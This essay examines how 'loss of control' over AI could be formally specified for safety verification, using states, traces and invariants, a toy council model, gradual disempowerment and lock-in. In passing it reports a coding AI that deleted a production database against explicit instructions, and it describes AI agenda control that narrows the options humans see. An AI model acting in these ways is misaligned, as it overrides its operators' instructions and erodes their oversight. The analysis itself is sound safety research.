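# Loss of control as a property of states, traces or sets of traces

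## World models, states, traces and what "loss of control" means

In AI safety and policy, "loss of control" refers to situations in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, or can no longer steer the things they care about because of what those systems do. The term has moved from research papers into law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most capable AI models should identify and report, and that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. They also found that the field has no agreed definition.

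Some researchers want to prove mathematically that a powerful AI system will not take control away from people. A rough definition of loss of control is enough for many purposes, but a proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen. The simplest kind of statement describes the world at a single moment and specifies which arrangements leave people in control. More demanding statements describe how the world changes over time, what people could still do from their current situation, or what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The choice among these matters in practice because statements about single moments are usually the easiest to prove and to monitor.

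### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for proofs of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand.

The framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically the states the world can be in and how it moves between them, given what the AI and people do. A *safety specification* defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Without a world model, a verifier could only check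 how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs, but loss of control depends more on the consequences of those outputs than on the outputs themselves.

The world model has to describe the world in enough detail for the specification to make sense. The choice of variables therefore limits what anyone can specify. If the model has no variable for human skill, for example, a specification can't require that "the operators still know how to do this themselves". Dalrymple and colleagues add that a more abstract model can make verification easier but may be less accurate. Because people are hard to model accurately, they suggest *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists the things a person might do without predicting which will happen, and the verifier has to establish that the specification holds for all of them. They also suggest that the model should over-approximate the real system where feasible,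 that is, allow everything the system can do and possibly more.

Specifications in this framework can cover more than single moments. Dalrymple and colleagues expressly allow temporal logics (formal languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), causal counterfactual queries, and hyperproperties, which are conditions on all of a system's possible runs taken together. They point out that reward functions, the usual way to specify a machine-learning system's goal, typically cannot express these. An objection to single-moment specifications is therefore about which specification to write, not about guaranteed-safe AI itself.

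Engineers are used to the simple kind, though. Dalrymple and colleagues mention guarantees that a drone or robot will stay in a safe region as one of the routine specifications in automated controller design. Engineers may be inclined to treat loss of control the same way, by defining the region of world states in which people are in charge and proving that the AI never takes the world outside it.

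### A city council and two AIs

A toy world model, far too small to be realistic, is enough to make the vocabulary exact. Each year a city council needs a budget, and the only candidates are A and B. The council either sets the budget itself or delegates the job to an AI. Either way it gives an instruction, naming the budget it wants. Four variables describe a year:

| Variable | Values | Meaning |
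|---|---|---|
| c | 0, 1, 2, 3 | the council's competence at budgeting when the year begins |
| mode | self, delegate | who sets this year's budget |
| u | A, B | the council's instruction |
| o | A, B | the budget that takes effect |

The rules are these:

- A self-run year raises c by one, up to a maximum of 3. A delegated year lowers it by one, down to a minimum of 0.
- At c = 0 the council no longer knows how to write a budget and can only delegate.
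- In a self-run year the council gets what it wants, so o = u.
- In a delegated year the outcome depends on which AI the council has. The Follower AI sets o = u. The Fixed AI sets o = A, whatever the instruction.

The council starts at c = 3. Its choices of mode and instruction are nondeterministic: subject to the rules, it may do anything.

A *state* is one assignment of values to all the variables at one time, written in the order (c, mode, u, o). In the state (2, delegate, B, B), a fairly competent council has delegated, asked for B and received B. The variables have 32 possible combinations, but the rules exclude most of them. At c = 0 there are two states, one for each instruction, because the mode must be delegation and the AI's rule fixes o. Each of the three higher levels of competence has four states, one for each pairing of mode and instruction. This gives 14 states with the Follower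 AI and 14 with the Fixed AI. The two models share ten states. The other four in each are those in which the council has delegated and asks for B, because the two AIs act differently only in that case.

A *transition* is a pair of states such that the second can follow the first a year later. After (2, delegate, B, B), competence is 1 and the council can choose its mode and instruction, so four states can come next. After (1, delegate, A, A), competence is 0 and delegation is the only option, so only two states can come next. Competence then stays at 0, because delegation never raises it. Each model has 48 transitions.

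A *trace* is one complete run of the model, an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it. Writers on AI risk often call this a "trajectory".

### State predicates and invariants

A *state predicate* is a condition whose truth in a state depends only on the values of that state's variables. For example, "o = u" means that the council got the budget it asked for, and "c ≥ 1" means that the council could have done the job itself. A state predicate is equivalent to the set of states in which it is true. The drone engineers' "safe region" is one such set.

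An *invariant* is a state predicate that holds in every reachable state, meaning every state that some trace passes through. The predicate o = u is an invariant with the Follower AI but not with the Fixed AI, where it fails whenever the council delegates and asks for B. The predicate c ≥ 1 is not an invariant in either model, because three delegated years in a row take c from 3 to 0.

Proving an invariant does not require going through the traces. It is enough to find an *inductive invariant*, a state predicate P with two features:

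1. P holds in every state in which the model can start.
2. For every transition from a state s to a state s′, if P holds in s, then P holds in s′.

If both are true, P holds in the first state, hence in the second, and so on along every trace, however long, even though the verifier checks only one step at a time.

Some invariants need strengthening before this works. Suppose the council passes a bylaw under which it must set the budget itself in the year after any delegated year. Competence then moves only between 3 and 2, so c ≥ 2 is an invariant, but it is not yet inductive. The state (2, delegate, A, A) satisfies c ≥ 2, and the year after it has c = 1. That state never occurs under the bylaw, because the council can only be at 2 if it delegated last year, and so must do the work itself this year. But c ≥ 2 alone does not rule the state out. The stronger condition "c = 3, or else c = 2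 and mode = self" does. From c = 3, a self-run year leads back to c = 3, and a delegated year leads to c = 2 with the mode fixed as self. From c = 2 in self mode, the next year has c = 3. Every step preserves this condition, which implies c ≥ 2, so the original claim is proved as well. Finding such a strengthening can take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical.

The saving is large even in a toy model. Starting from c = 3, the council model without the bylaw allows 561,152 different ten-year runs, and that number grows with the length of the period, while the number of transitions stays at 48.

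State predicates are also easy to observe if someone can measure the variables. An auditor who reads off c, mode, u and o in a given year can tell whether o = u without records of earlier years, a forecast, or a view about what the council might have done instead. When an invariant fails, she can identify the state and date in which it failed. Anyone who proposes a more complicated specification for loss of control has to explain why it is worth giving up this ease of observation.

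### How current definitions describe lost control

This section starts with how people define "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses slightly different wording. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice. Stix and colleagues offer a scale of degrees instead of a single definition, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) first defines control itself.

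| Source | When people have lost control | Words that concern more than the present state |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody controls the AI systems, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" | regaining, costly, impossible |
| *Singapore Consensus* | AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control" | path, regaining |
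| EU Code of Practice, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | ability, reliably |
| Stix and colleagues | By degrees, according to the severity of the harm and its persistence, meaning the difficulty of interrupting the "harm trajectory" | interrupting, trajectory |
| Chin and colleagues | Someone can no longer set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them | ability, reliably, foregone conclusion |

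All five definitions refer to what can happen, or to what would happen under other conditions. They were not written as formulas, so it is not a flaw that they don't translate neatly into one.

Whether people can *regain* control depends on which actions remain open to them and what they would have to sacrifice to take them. Gruetzemacher first classifies incidents by whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible", because incidents of the first kind need a response plan, while those of the second can only be prevented. He also argues that security engineering can shift a scenario from impossible to extremely costly, for instance by giving people a physical means of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. The AI system might behave identically in both scenarios, even though people's options for responding differ.

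A *path* is a sequence of states, so the wording of the Singapore Consensus is nearly an explicit reference to traces. The word "clear" adds a condition about knowledge, since a path can exist without anyone knowing about it. The document also covers cases in which people passively cede control, and cases in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers call the latter gradual disempowerment, the erosion of human influence over social systems through many small steps.

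The central word in the EU Code is *ability*, which concerns attempts that people may never make. If nobody has tried to shut a model down, the record of its operation so far may look the same whether or not an attempt would succeed. *Reliably* means that people must be able to succeed across many attempts, in varying circumstances.

These differences in wording affect which real events count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU Code's definition, because the users could not reliably direct the system. It does not count under the definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which also included "no clear path to regaining control", because regaining control was simple. The two definitions differ on whether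 recoverability matters, even if everyone agrees about what state the database was in.

Stix and colleagues propose a scale with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, is the closer of the two to a state predicate. Persistence is about possible interventions: how hard it is to stop the AI from taking further harmful actions, and how hard it is to halt the damage it has already set in motion. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature, 12 were concrete enough to plot. They used the same estimate of economic damage on both axes for each of these, so their data cannot show how far severity and persistence differ. They also left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, so the scale has not been applied to the case in which the state at a single moment is likely to be least informative.

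The nearest thing to a definition of loss of control by states comes from safety engineering. Barrett and colleagues use a method called STAMP, which treats a plant, an aircraft or an organisation as a controller that keeps a process within certain bounds, called safety constraints. Control is lost when the system operates outside those bounds. Where the bounds are limits on present values, this condition is a usable state predicate. But the hazards in the accompanying analysis are states that *can lead* to losses, so an analyst has to consider what might follow from each state before listing it as hazardous. This suggests that a defender of state predicates might do the reasoning about futures once, beforehand, and store the answer as a set of states.

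Some definitions mention states but are hard to express as properties of single states. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes a formulation from the Institute for Security and Technology on which an operator has lost control when, among other things, they can no longer "revert the system to a previous safe state". The safe state may be well defined, but the formulation also depends on whether the operator can get back to it from the current state, which is a relation between two states. The paper also describes a shift in the literature from treating loss of control as a threshold that the world either crosses or does not, to treating it as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency. A definition by states can handle degree by assigning each state a number instead of a yes or no, but build-up over time is harder to accommodate.

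Chin and colleagues show the issue most clearly, because they define goals in terms of states but need more than states to define control. A goal, for them, is a desired world state or a non-empty set of desired world states, which is a state predicate in the vocabulary above. One of their examples is keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C, which picks out every state in which the office is between 18 and 22 degrees. Control is the ability to set such goals and reliably reach them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. The world can therefore end up in a desired state without anyone being in control. Humanity may want the sun to rise tomorrow, and it will, but Chin and colleagues deny that this puts humanity in control of the sunrise, because it would have happened without any action. Similarly, people do win honest lotteries, but winning one is not a goal that anyone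 can reliably achieve.

A verifier can't use their definition as it stands. They leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, and they insist that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so a council might lose control of its budget without losing control of the city. Anyone writing a specification must first settle what the two words mean, whose control is at issue and at which level of goals. The definition does provide a principled way to say that a goal came about without anyone being in control of it.

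### The matched-pair test

Words like "ability" and "path" are grounds for suspecting that loss of control is not a property of states, but they don't prove it, because a well-chosen set of variables might still capture the information. A sharper test is to look for two cases in which every state variable has the same value, but people have control in only one. A state predicate has only one value in any given state, so it must have the same value in both cases and will be wrong about one of them.

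The council model supplies a pair. The state (2, delegate, A, A), in which the council has delegated, asked for A and received A, occurs with both AIs. With the Follower AI, budget A took effect because the council asked for it. With the Fixed AI, once the council has delegated, budget A takes effect whatever the council asked for, which makes it a foregone conclusion in the sense of Chin and colleagues. No formula in c, mode, u and o can distinguish the two years.

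This pair shows that a state predicate cannot distinguish the two AIs in that one year. The invariant o = u still distinguishes them when a verifier checks each whole model, because the verifier also considers the years in which the council asks for B. Showing that invariants can fail too requires two systems with exactly the same reachable states, only one of which leaves people in control.

Two cases can be in the same state and still differ in their pasts, their future options, or what would have happened under a different instruction. For a fair test, the judgement that control differs should rest on one of the published definitions, and the two cases should agree on every variable in the model.

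Even then, a successful pair only counts against state predicates over the variables in the model. Chin and colleagues' office can be at 20 degrees on a mild day with its heating broken. The temperature does not reveal the fault, but a second variable for the condition of the heating would. Similarly, a defender of states can add a variable to the council model that names the AI, and the pair above is then no longer a counterexample. This is legitimate, since Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be as fine-grained as its specification needs. But someone must be able to find out the new variable's value in the real world, and the verifier has a larger model to check.

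## Gradual disempowerment and properties of a single trace

Gradual disempowerment is an obvious candidate for a kind of lost control that no state predicate can capture, because no single moment in the process stands out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the process and described how it might happen.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. They attribute this partly to deliberate steering, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but suspect that a larger reason is that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen such a system run without them.

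Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms have to make what people want. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that keep people in charge. The decline in wages and influence can begin before AI is able to do the work, because workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

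Ideas, too, have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a belief in circulation regardless of its effect on people. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. An automated police force also has no officers who might refuse an order.

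Losses in one system contribute to losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion to make further replacement easier. A remedy for losses in one system can also cause losses in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state for income just as it stops needing their taxes.

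None of this requires an AI to seize anything or even disobey. Each system can do what its users ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar path, in which managers and generals make a series of small, sensible-looking decisions to rely on AI, people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the AI off becomes too disruptive to consider. Similarly, in the council model, three delegated years in a row leave the council unable to write a budget, although no AI takes over in any of those years.

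### Two objections

The main criticism is that the scenario needs some further cause to disempower everybody. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever the AIs earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reason to stop before disempowering themselves. The notes include a guess that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

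The original paper already contains part of the reply. Dividends and tax-funded incomes reach people only while a state enforces property rights and pays out, and the state's own incentives also change. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. An AI aligned with a ministry serves the ministry's goals, which may no longer be those of the citizens or even of the minister. This reply is good for ordinary citizens but weaker for the people at the very top, because Kulveit and colleagues give little detail about how those people would lose out.

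For anyone writing a specification, much of this dispute is about whose control is at stake. If a few officials keep control and everyone else loses it, the specification "some human is in control" is satisfied but "the citizens are in control" is not. The specification therefore needs to name the person or group, as Chin and colleagues insist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, to the screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. People also react to what they expect a technology to do, so fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before it arrives. He expects different countries to take different paths, with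 conflict and reversals along the way, but accepts that some may still end in disempowerment.

"Only" is a little strong, since Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and argue that they often won't. But they say little about mass resistance beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it.

In a world model, resistance is a rule about what happens next. If the council always takes the work back when its competence falls to 1, competence never reaches 0, and c ≥ 1 is an invariant. A verifier may use that rule only if someone can show that the council *will* resist. If it only might, the model still contains traces in which it doesn't, and a proof has to cover them. Jedlička's argument therefore bears on how likely gradual disempowerment is, but doesn't change what counts as a violation. That likelihood matters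 a great deal for a certificate that bounds the probability of a violation.

### Trace properties, safety and liveness

A *trace property* is a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies it if every one of the system's traces belongs to the set. Every invariant has an equivalent trace property, namely the set of traces in which the state predicate holds every year. Trace properties can also express conditions on order and timing, such as "the council never delegates twice in a row".

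Computer scientists often write such conditions in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and X means "in the next state". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives a short introduction.

Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard exact definitions:

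- A trace property P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- A trace property P is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts it in P.

A "continuation" here is any sequence of states, including those that the rules of a particular model forbid. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

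Here is a safety property for the council:

□(mode = delegate → (X(mode = self) ∧ XX(mode = self)))

The rule requires two self-run years after every delegated year, so any three years in a row contain at most one delegated year. If a council breaks it, the violation happens on a specific date, and nothing the council does later can undo it.

A liveness property for the council is:

□◇(mode = self)

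Suppose we require that, at every point, the council will run a budget itself in some later year. A thousand years of delegation would not violate this requirement, because the council might run the budget itself the year after. Similarly, no finite record of events can disprove a promise that people will *eventually* take back control. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the council must run a budget itself within five years of any delegation, a record of those five years is enough to show a violation.

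In the council model, the liveness formula □◇(mode = self) is equivalent to a condition on states. If competence ever reaches 0, every later year is delegated and the formula fails. If competence never reaches 0, the council never delegates three years in a row, because that always brings competence to 0, so mode = self keeps recurring. The formula therefore holds in exactly those traces in which c ≥ 1 every year, and a verifier who knows the rules can replace it with a predicate on the current state. Temporal operators in a specification are therefore not enough to show that loss of control is a property of traces rather than states.

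The word "gradual" covers three different claims about how people lose control, and only two of them supply such an argument.

### A level that falls slowly

On the simplest reading, people's influence is a quantity that declines gradually until too little is left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency this way, as a level between 0 and 1 in an assessed state, and treats the permanent loss of agency separately. "Agency is at least 0.3" is then an ordinary state predicate.

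It is hard to say why the threshold should be 0.3 and not 0.29, because the word "control" is vague. Nobody can point to the decision that ended people's control, just as nobody can point to the grain whose removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap. This difficulty would remain even if everyone knew the complete history, or if influence had dropped to 0.29 overnight.

Engineers meet the same difficulty with ordinary conditions on states. Sogokon and colleagues describe a German traffic rule that an overtaking driver must not "endanger" the driver behind. Other researchers had to choose a precise meaning for "endangered" before they could formalise the rule. The treatment of vagueness in Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) suits verification quite well. It counts a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. A verifier can apply this by proving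 the strictest acceptable version of a condition. If people disagree about whether a council needs c ≥ 1 or c ≥ 2 to be in control, a proof of c ≥ 2 satisfies both sides. If only c ≥ 1 holds, the case is borderline, and more information about the past won't settle it.

Slowness doesn't help a decline escape an invariant, either. A person watching the council might miss a fall of one point a year, but a verifier checks every reachable state, however many steps it takes to get there. Kulveit and colleagues do warn that a booming economy could mask people's loss of influence. That is a reason to measure something other than GDP. Several of the measures they propose have a value at a given time, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. (Researchers have also begun to look for disempowerment in people's conversations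 with AI, although *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes this "situational" kind from the more permanent and structural kind.)

### Rate, order and accumulation

A stronger claim is that the pattern of change matters as well as the level. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to develop defences against harmful ideas. A society that reaches a given level of AI influence over fifty years may be better off than one that reaches it in five. The order of events could matter too, because citizens have more bargaining power to secure legal rights while the state still needs their labour. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, while millions of them add up to a world in which nobody is really deciding anything.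 He wants to track trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation.

The council can show what a state predicate misses in such cases. Start at c = 3 and compare two histories:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Competence at the start of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First council | self | self | delegate | 2 |
| Second council | delegate | delegate | self | 2 |

The first council's c stays at 3 for two years and then drops to 2. The second council's c drops to 2, then to 1, and then rises back to 2. In year 4 both councils might run the budget themselves, ask for A and get A, which puts both in the state (2, self, A, A). No formula in c, mode, u and o can then distinguish them, even though only the first has had at most one delegated year in the last three.

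An invariant might still rule out the second council, because it passes through c = 1. A harder test uses two whole systems with exactly the same reachable states, only one of which meets the requirement. Two bylaws provide them. Under the *one-year bylaw*, used earlier as an example of strengthening an invariant, the council must set the budget itself in the year after any delegated year. Under the *two-year bylaw*, it must do so in the next two years.

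With the Follower AI, both bylaws allow the same six states. The council may run the budget or delegate at c = 3 and must run it at c = 2, with either instruction in each case. Any state predicate over the four variables that is an invariant under one bylaw is therefore an invariant under the other. The systems differ only in that the one-year bylaw lets a delegated year at c = 3 follow a self-run year at c = 2. The council can then delegate every other year forever, which puts two delegated years into some stretches of three. The temporal formula for "at most one in three" does distinguish the systems, since only the two-year bylaw satisfies it.

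It is less clear whether this is a difference in *control*. Both councils always have a competence of at least 2, and the AI follows instructions in both cases. A rule about frequency makes sense if frequent delegation does harm that c doesn't measure. For example, voters might lose interest in budgets that the council no longer debates. The obvious response would then be to add a variable for the voters' interest.

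### How control changed hands

On the third reading, it matters how people came to have less control, even if they end up in the same position. One council might debate whether to delegate its budget to an AI, take advice and vote to do it. Another might lose its accountants one by one, fail to replace them, and end up relying on the AI without anyone having decided to. Many people would see a loss of control only in the second case.

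In political philosophy, Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) draws a similar contrast between two kinds of principle for judging whether a distribution of goods is just. *End-result principles* depend only on who has what, while *historical principles* also depend on how people came to have it. On Nozick's view, a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly from nature or received it through a fair transfer, so two societies with identical distributions can differ in justice if one distribution arose by gift and exchange and the other by theft. A state predicate for loss of control is an end-result principle, while someone who distinguishes authorised delegation from drift is using a historical one.

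*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that "the terminal state, not any particular route, is the proper object of concern", because two different routes lead to it. Kulveit and colleagues trace the loss of effective human authority to competition among many systems, whereas *The Veto Variable* derives the same outcome from the rational strategy of a single AI that maximises human welfare. This convergence is a good reason to guard against the end state, since blocking one route would leave the other open, but it doesn't show that routes are irrelevant. A car can change hands by sale or by theft, and the difference matters even if the car ends up in the same place.

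Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, and compares it to the decline of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution. The word "peaceful" describes how power moved, so his question already treats the way power is lost as relevant. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also defends handing decisions to AI, but on the grounds that an aligned AI might decide better than people do. That defence depends on who receives the power, which a variable describing the AI could capture.

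Traces alone do not settle whether a handover was legitimate. If no state records whether the council agreed to delegate, no trace records it either. The model needs a new variable, say v, which is true in a year when the council votes to delegate. Then a temporal formula can require that no delegated year follows a self-run year without a vote:

□((mode = self ∧ X(mode = delegate)) → X v)

Even the formula about votes may miss a loss of control. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural drift is hard to notice because people judge a culture by preferences that the same culture has formed. Boudreaux describes a related mechanism, *agenda control*, in which the AI casts no vote but selects the options that people see. If AI-written briefings stop mentioning budget B, the council may vote to delegate, ask for A every year and receive it. The predicate o = u and the formula about votes both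 hold throughout. To distinguish this council from one that considered both budgets and preferred A, the model would need variables for what the members knew and how their preferences formed. The modeller cannot include everything, and whatever she leaves out will be missing from both the states and the traces.

### Putting the past into the state

Defenders of state predicates have a strong reply, which is that the present state can store the relevant part of the past. Computer scientists use a *history variable* for this, which records something about earlier states without affecting what the system does. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991) gives exact conditions under which adding a history variable leaves a system's behaviour unchanged.

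To check "at most one delegated year in any three", the council model only needs to store the modes of the previous two years. Each stored mode has two possible values, so the 14 original states become at most 14 × 2 × 2 = 56. If the two years before the start count as self-run, only 26 of these are reachable, because competence and past modes constrain each other. For example, a council at c = 3 can't have delegated last year. The requirement is now a state predicate, which holds when at most one of this year's mode and the two stored modes is "delegate". It holds in all three years of the first council's history but fails in year 2 of the second's, when that council delegates for the second year in a row. It is an invariant under the two-year bylaw but not under the one-year bylaw.

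A *monitor automaton* does the same job by storing a verdict on the past instead of the raw facts. It is a small machine that runs alongside the system and moves between a fixed number of positions as events occur. Four positions are enough here:

| Position at the start of the year | After a self-run year | After a delegated year |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation in the last two years | No delegation in the last two years | Delegated last year |
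| Delegated last year | Delegated two years ago | Rule broken |
| Delegated two years ago | No delegation in the last two years | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The requirement becomes the invariant "the monitor never reaches *rule broken*". Four positions and 14 states again make at most 56 combinations, so a verifier can look for an inductive invariant and check single steps, as before. The same method works for the voting rule, with a variable that becomes true when the council votes to delegate and stays true until the council takes the work back. Similarly, an official can check whether a seller owns a house by looking up the current entry in the land registry, without retracing every sale since the house was built.

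This works for a safety property when a finite memory is enough to recognise every beginning that breaks it. All safety properties expressible in linear temporal logic meet that condition, although the monitor may be large, which can increase the computation needed for verification. Some simple safety properties don't meet it, such as the requirement that the council must never have delegated more often than it has run the budget itself. Adding one number to the state, the surplus of self-run years, turns this requirement into a state predicate, but the surplus can grow without limit, so the enlarged model has infinitely many states. The method fails for liveness properties for a different reason. No past, however long, violates □◇(mode = self) by itself, so a monitor can never report a violation. The invariant c ≥ 1 could replace that formula only because of the council's particular rules.

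Where it works, the reply removes most of the technical reason for preferring traces. But the auditor now needs a record of earlier years that someone began keeping early enough and that nobody has altered, which is a demanding requirement if AI systems keep the council's archives. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the original variables were insufficient. Somebody had to work out which traces were acceptable before deciding which two facts about the past to store.

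### When history matters and the present is still enough

People who study gradual disempowerment often stress that early choices shape later ones. Jedlička, for example, discusses path dependence in the history of railways. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over how far apart the rails should be, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. These events affected which gauges were adopted, but an engineer who wants to know which trains can run on a line tomorrow only needs to measure the rails, not learn their history.

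Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separated several claims that the phrase "path dependence" tends to blur. In a *state-dependent* process, the current state captures everything about the past that affects what happens next. In a *path-dependent* process in his strict sense, what happens next depends on the order of past events. Page called an intermediate case *phat dependence*, rearranging the letters of "path", because what happens next depends on which events happened and how often, but not on their order.

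His example of phat dependence is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one ball of each of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In the council's case, suppose an AI has a file containing one copy each of budget A and budget B. Each year it picks a copy from the file at random, adopts that budget, and files another copy of it.

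Early luck has lasting effects. If the AI picks A in the first year, the chance of A in the second rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The share of A in the file settles over time, and at the outset it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 1. The histories A, A, B and B, A, A are equally likely, since 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 both equal 1/12. Both leave three copies of A and two of B, so in both the chance of A next year is 3/5, and the probabilities of everything after that are the same too. The number of copies of each budget in the file is therefore enough to work out the probabilities of future choices, whatever order the copies arrived in.

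She does have to count them, though, because the share of A is too little information. In a file with one copy of each budget, one more A moves the share from 1/2 to 2/3. In a file with fifty of each, it moves the share from 1/2 to only 51/101. If she records only percentages, she can't tell the two files apart, and she might conclude that the process has some hidden dependence on history when she only needs to record the total as well. The counts also grow forever, so a complete description of the present may have no upper limit on its size.

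The council's competence, c, works in much the same way, except that the order of the years also matters. Two self-run years followed by a delegated one leave c at 2, while a delegated year followed by two self-run ones leaves it at 3, because the council has time to recover. Once c is known, though, knowing the order doesn't improve a forecast of what the council will be able to do.

Evidence that disempowerment builds up over time, or depends on early decisions, does not by itself count against state predicates. Claims about rate, order and accumulation are mostly claims about effects on people's skills, their institutions or their time to adapt, and a modeller who can measure those effects can include them in the state. Objections about consent are different, because a critic may hold that an unauthorised handover is wrong even if it leaves the council with the same skills, AI and options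 as an authorised one. Measuring skills or options better would not answer this objection. A state predicate can account for it only if the state includes a record of how the handover took place.

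## Lock-in and what can still be reached

A council that has drifted into delegating its budgets may be able to take the work back later. Writers on *lock-in* worry about changes that people can't reverse, or that they never will. Published definitions differ on which of these counts as lock-in, and the two need different specifications.

### Can't or won't

*What is lock-in* collects several definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in more narrowly, as a situation in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) is the highest authority in the world and its values never change. In *Here Are The Pathways*, lock-in requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer.

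In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill rejects the most natural definition of lock-in, a state that society cannot escape. That definition leaves out cases where powerful people keep a society as it is indefinitely while remaining able to change it, which MacAskill thinks are among the central cases of lock-in. Defining lock-in as a state that very probably persists has problems too, because a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts without staying in any one state.

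MacAskill prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature itself may appear only later. Lock-in then comes in degrees, and MacAskill treats it as a strong form of *persistent path-dependence*, which covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. Lock-in in this sense allows a great deal of change along the way. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by contrast, reads the phrase "value lock-in" in MacAskill's earlier book as a time when the values that control actions stop changing.

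Rulers have so far died, failed to pass on their exact values, and had no way to build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims after their deaths. MacAskill expects lock-in because advanced AI could remove all three limits. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this among the weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

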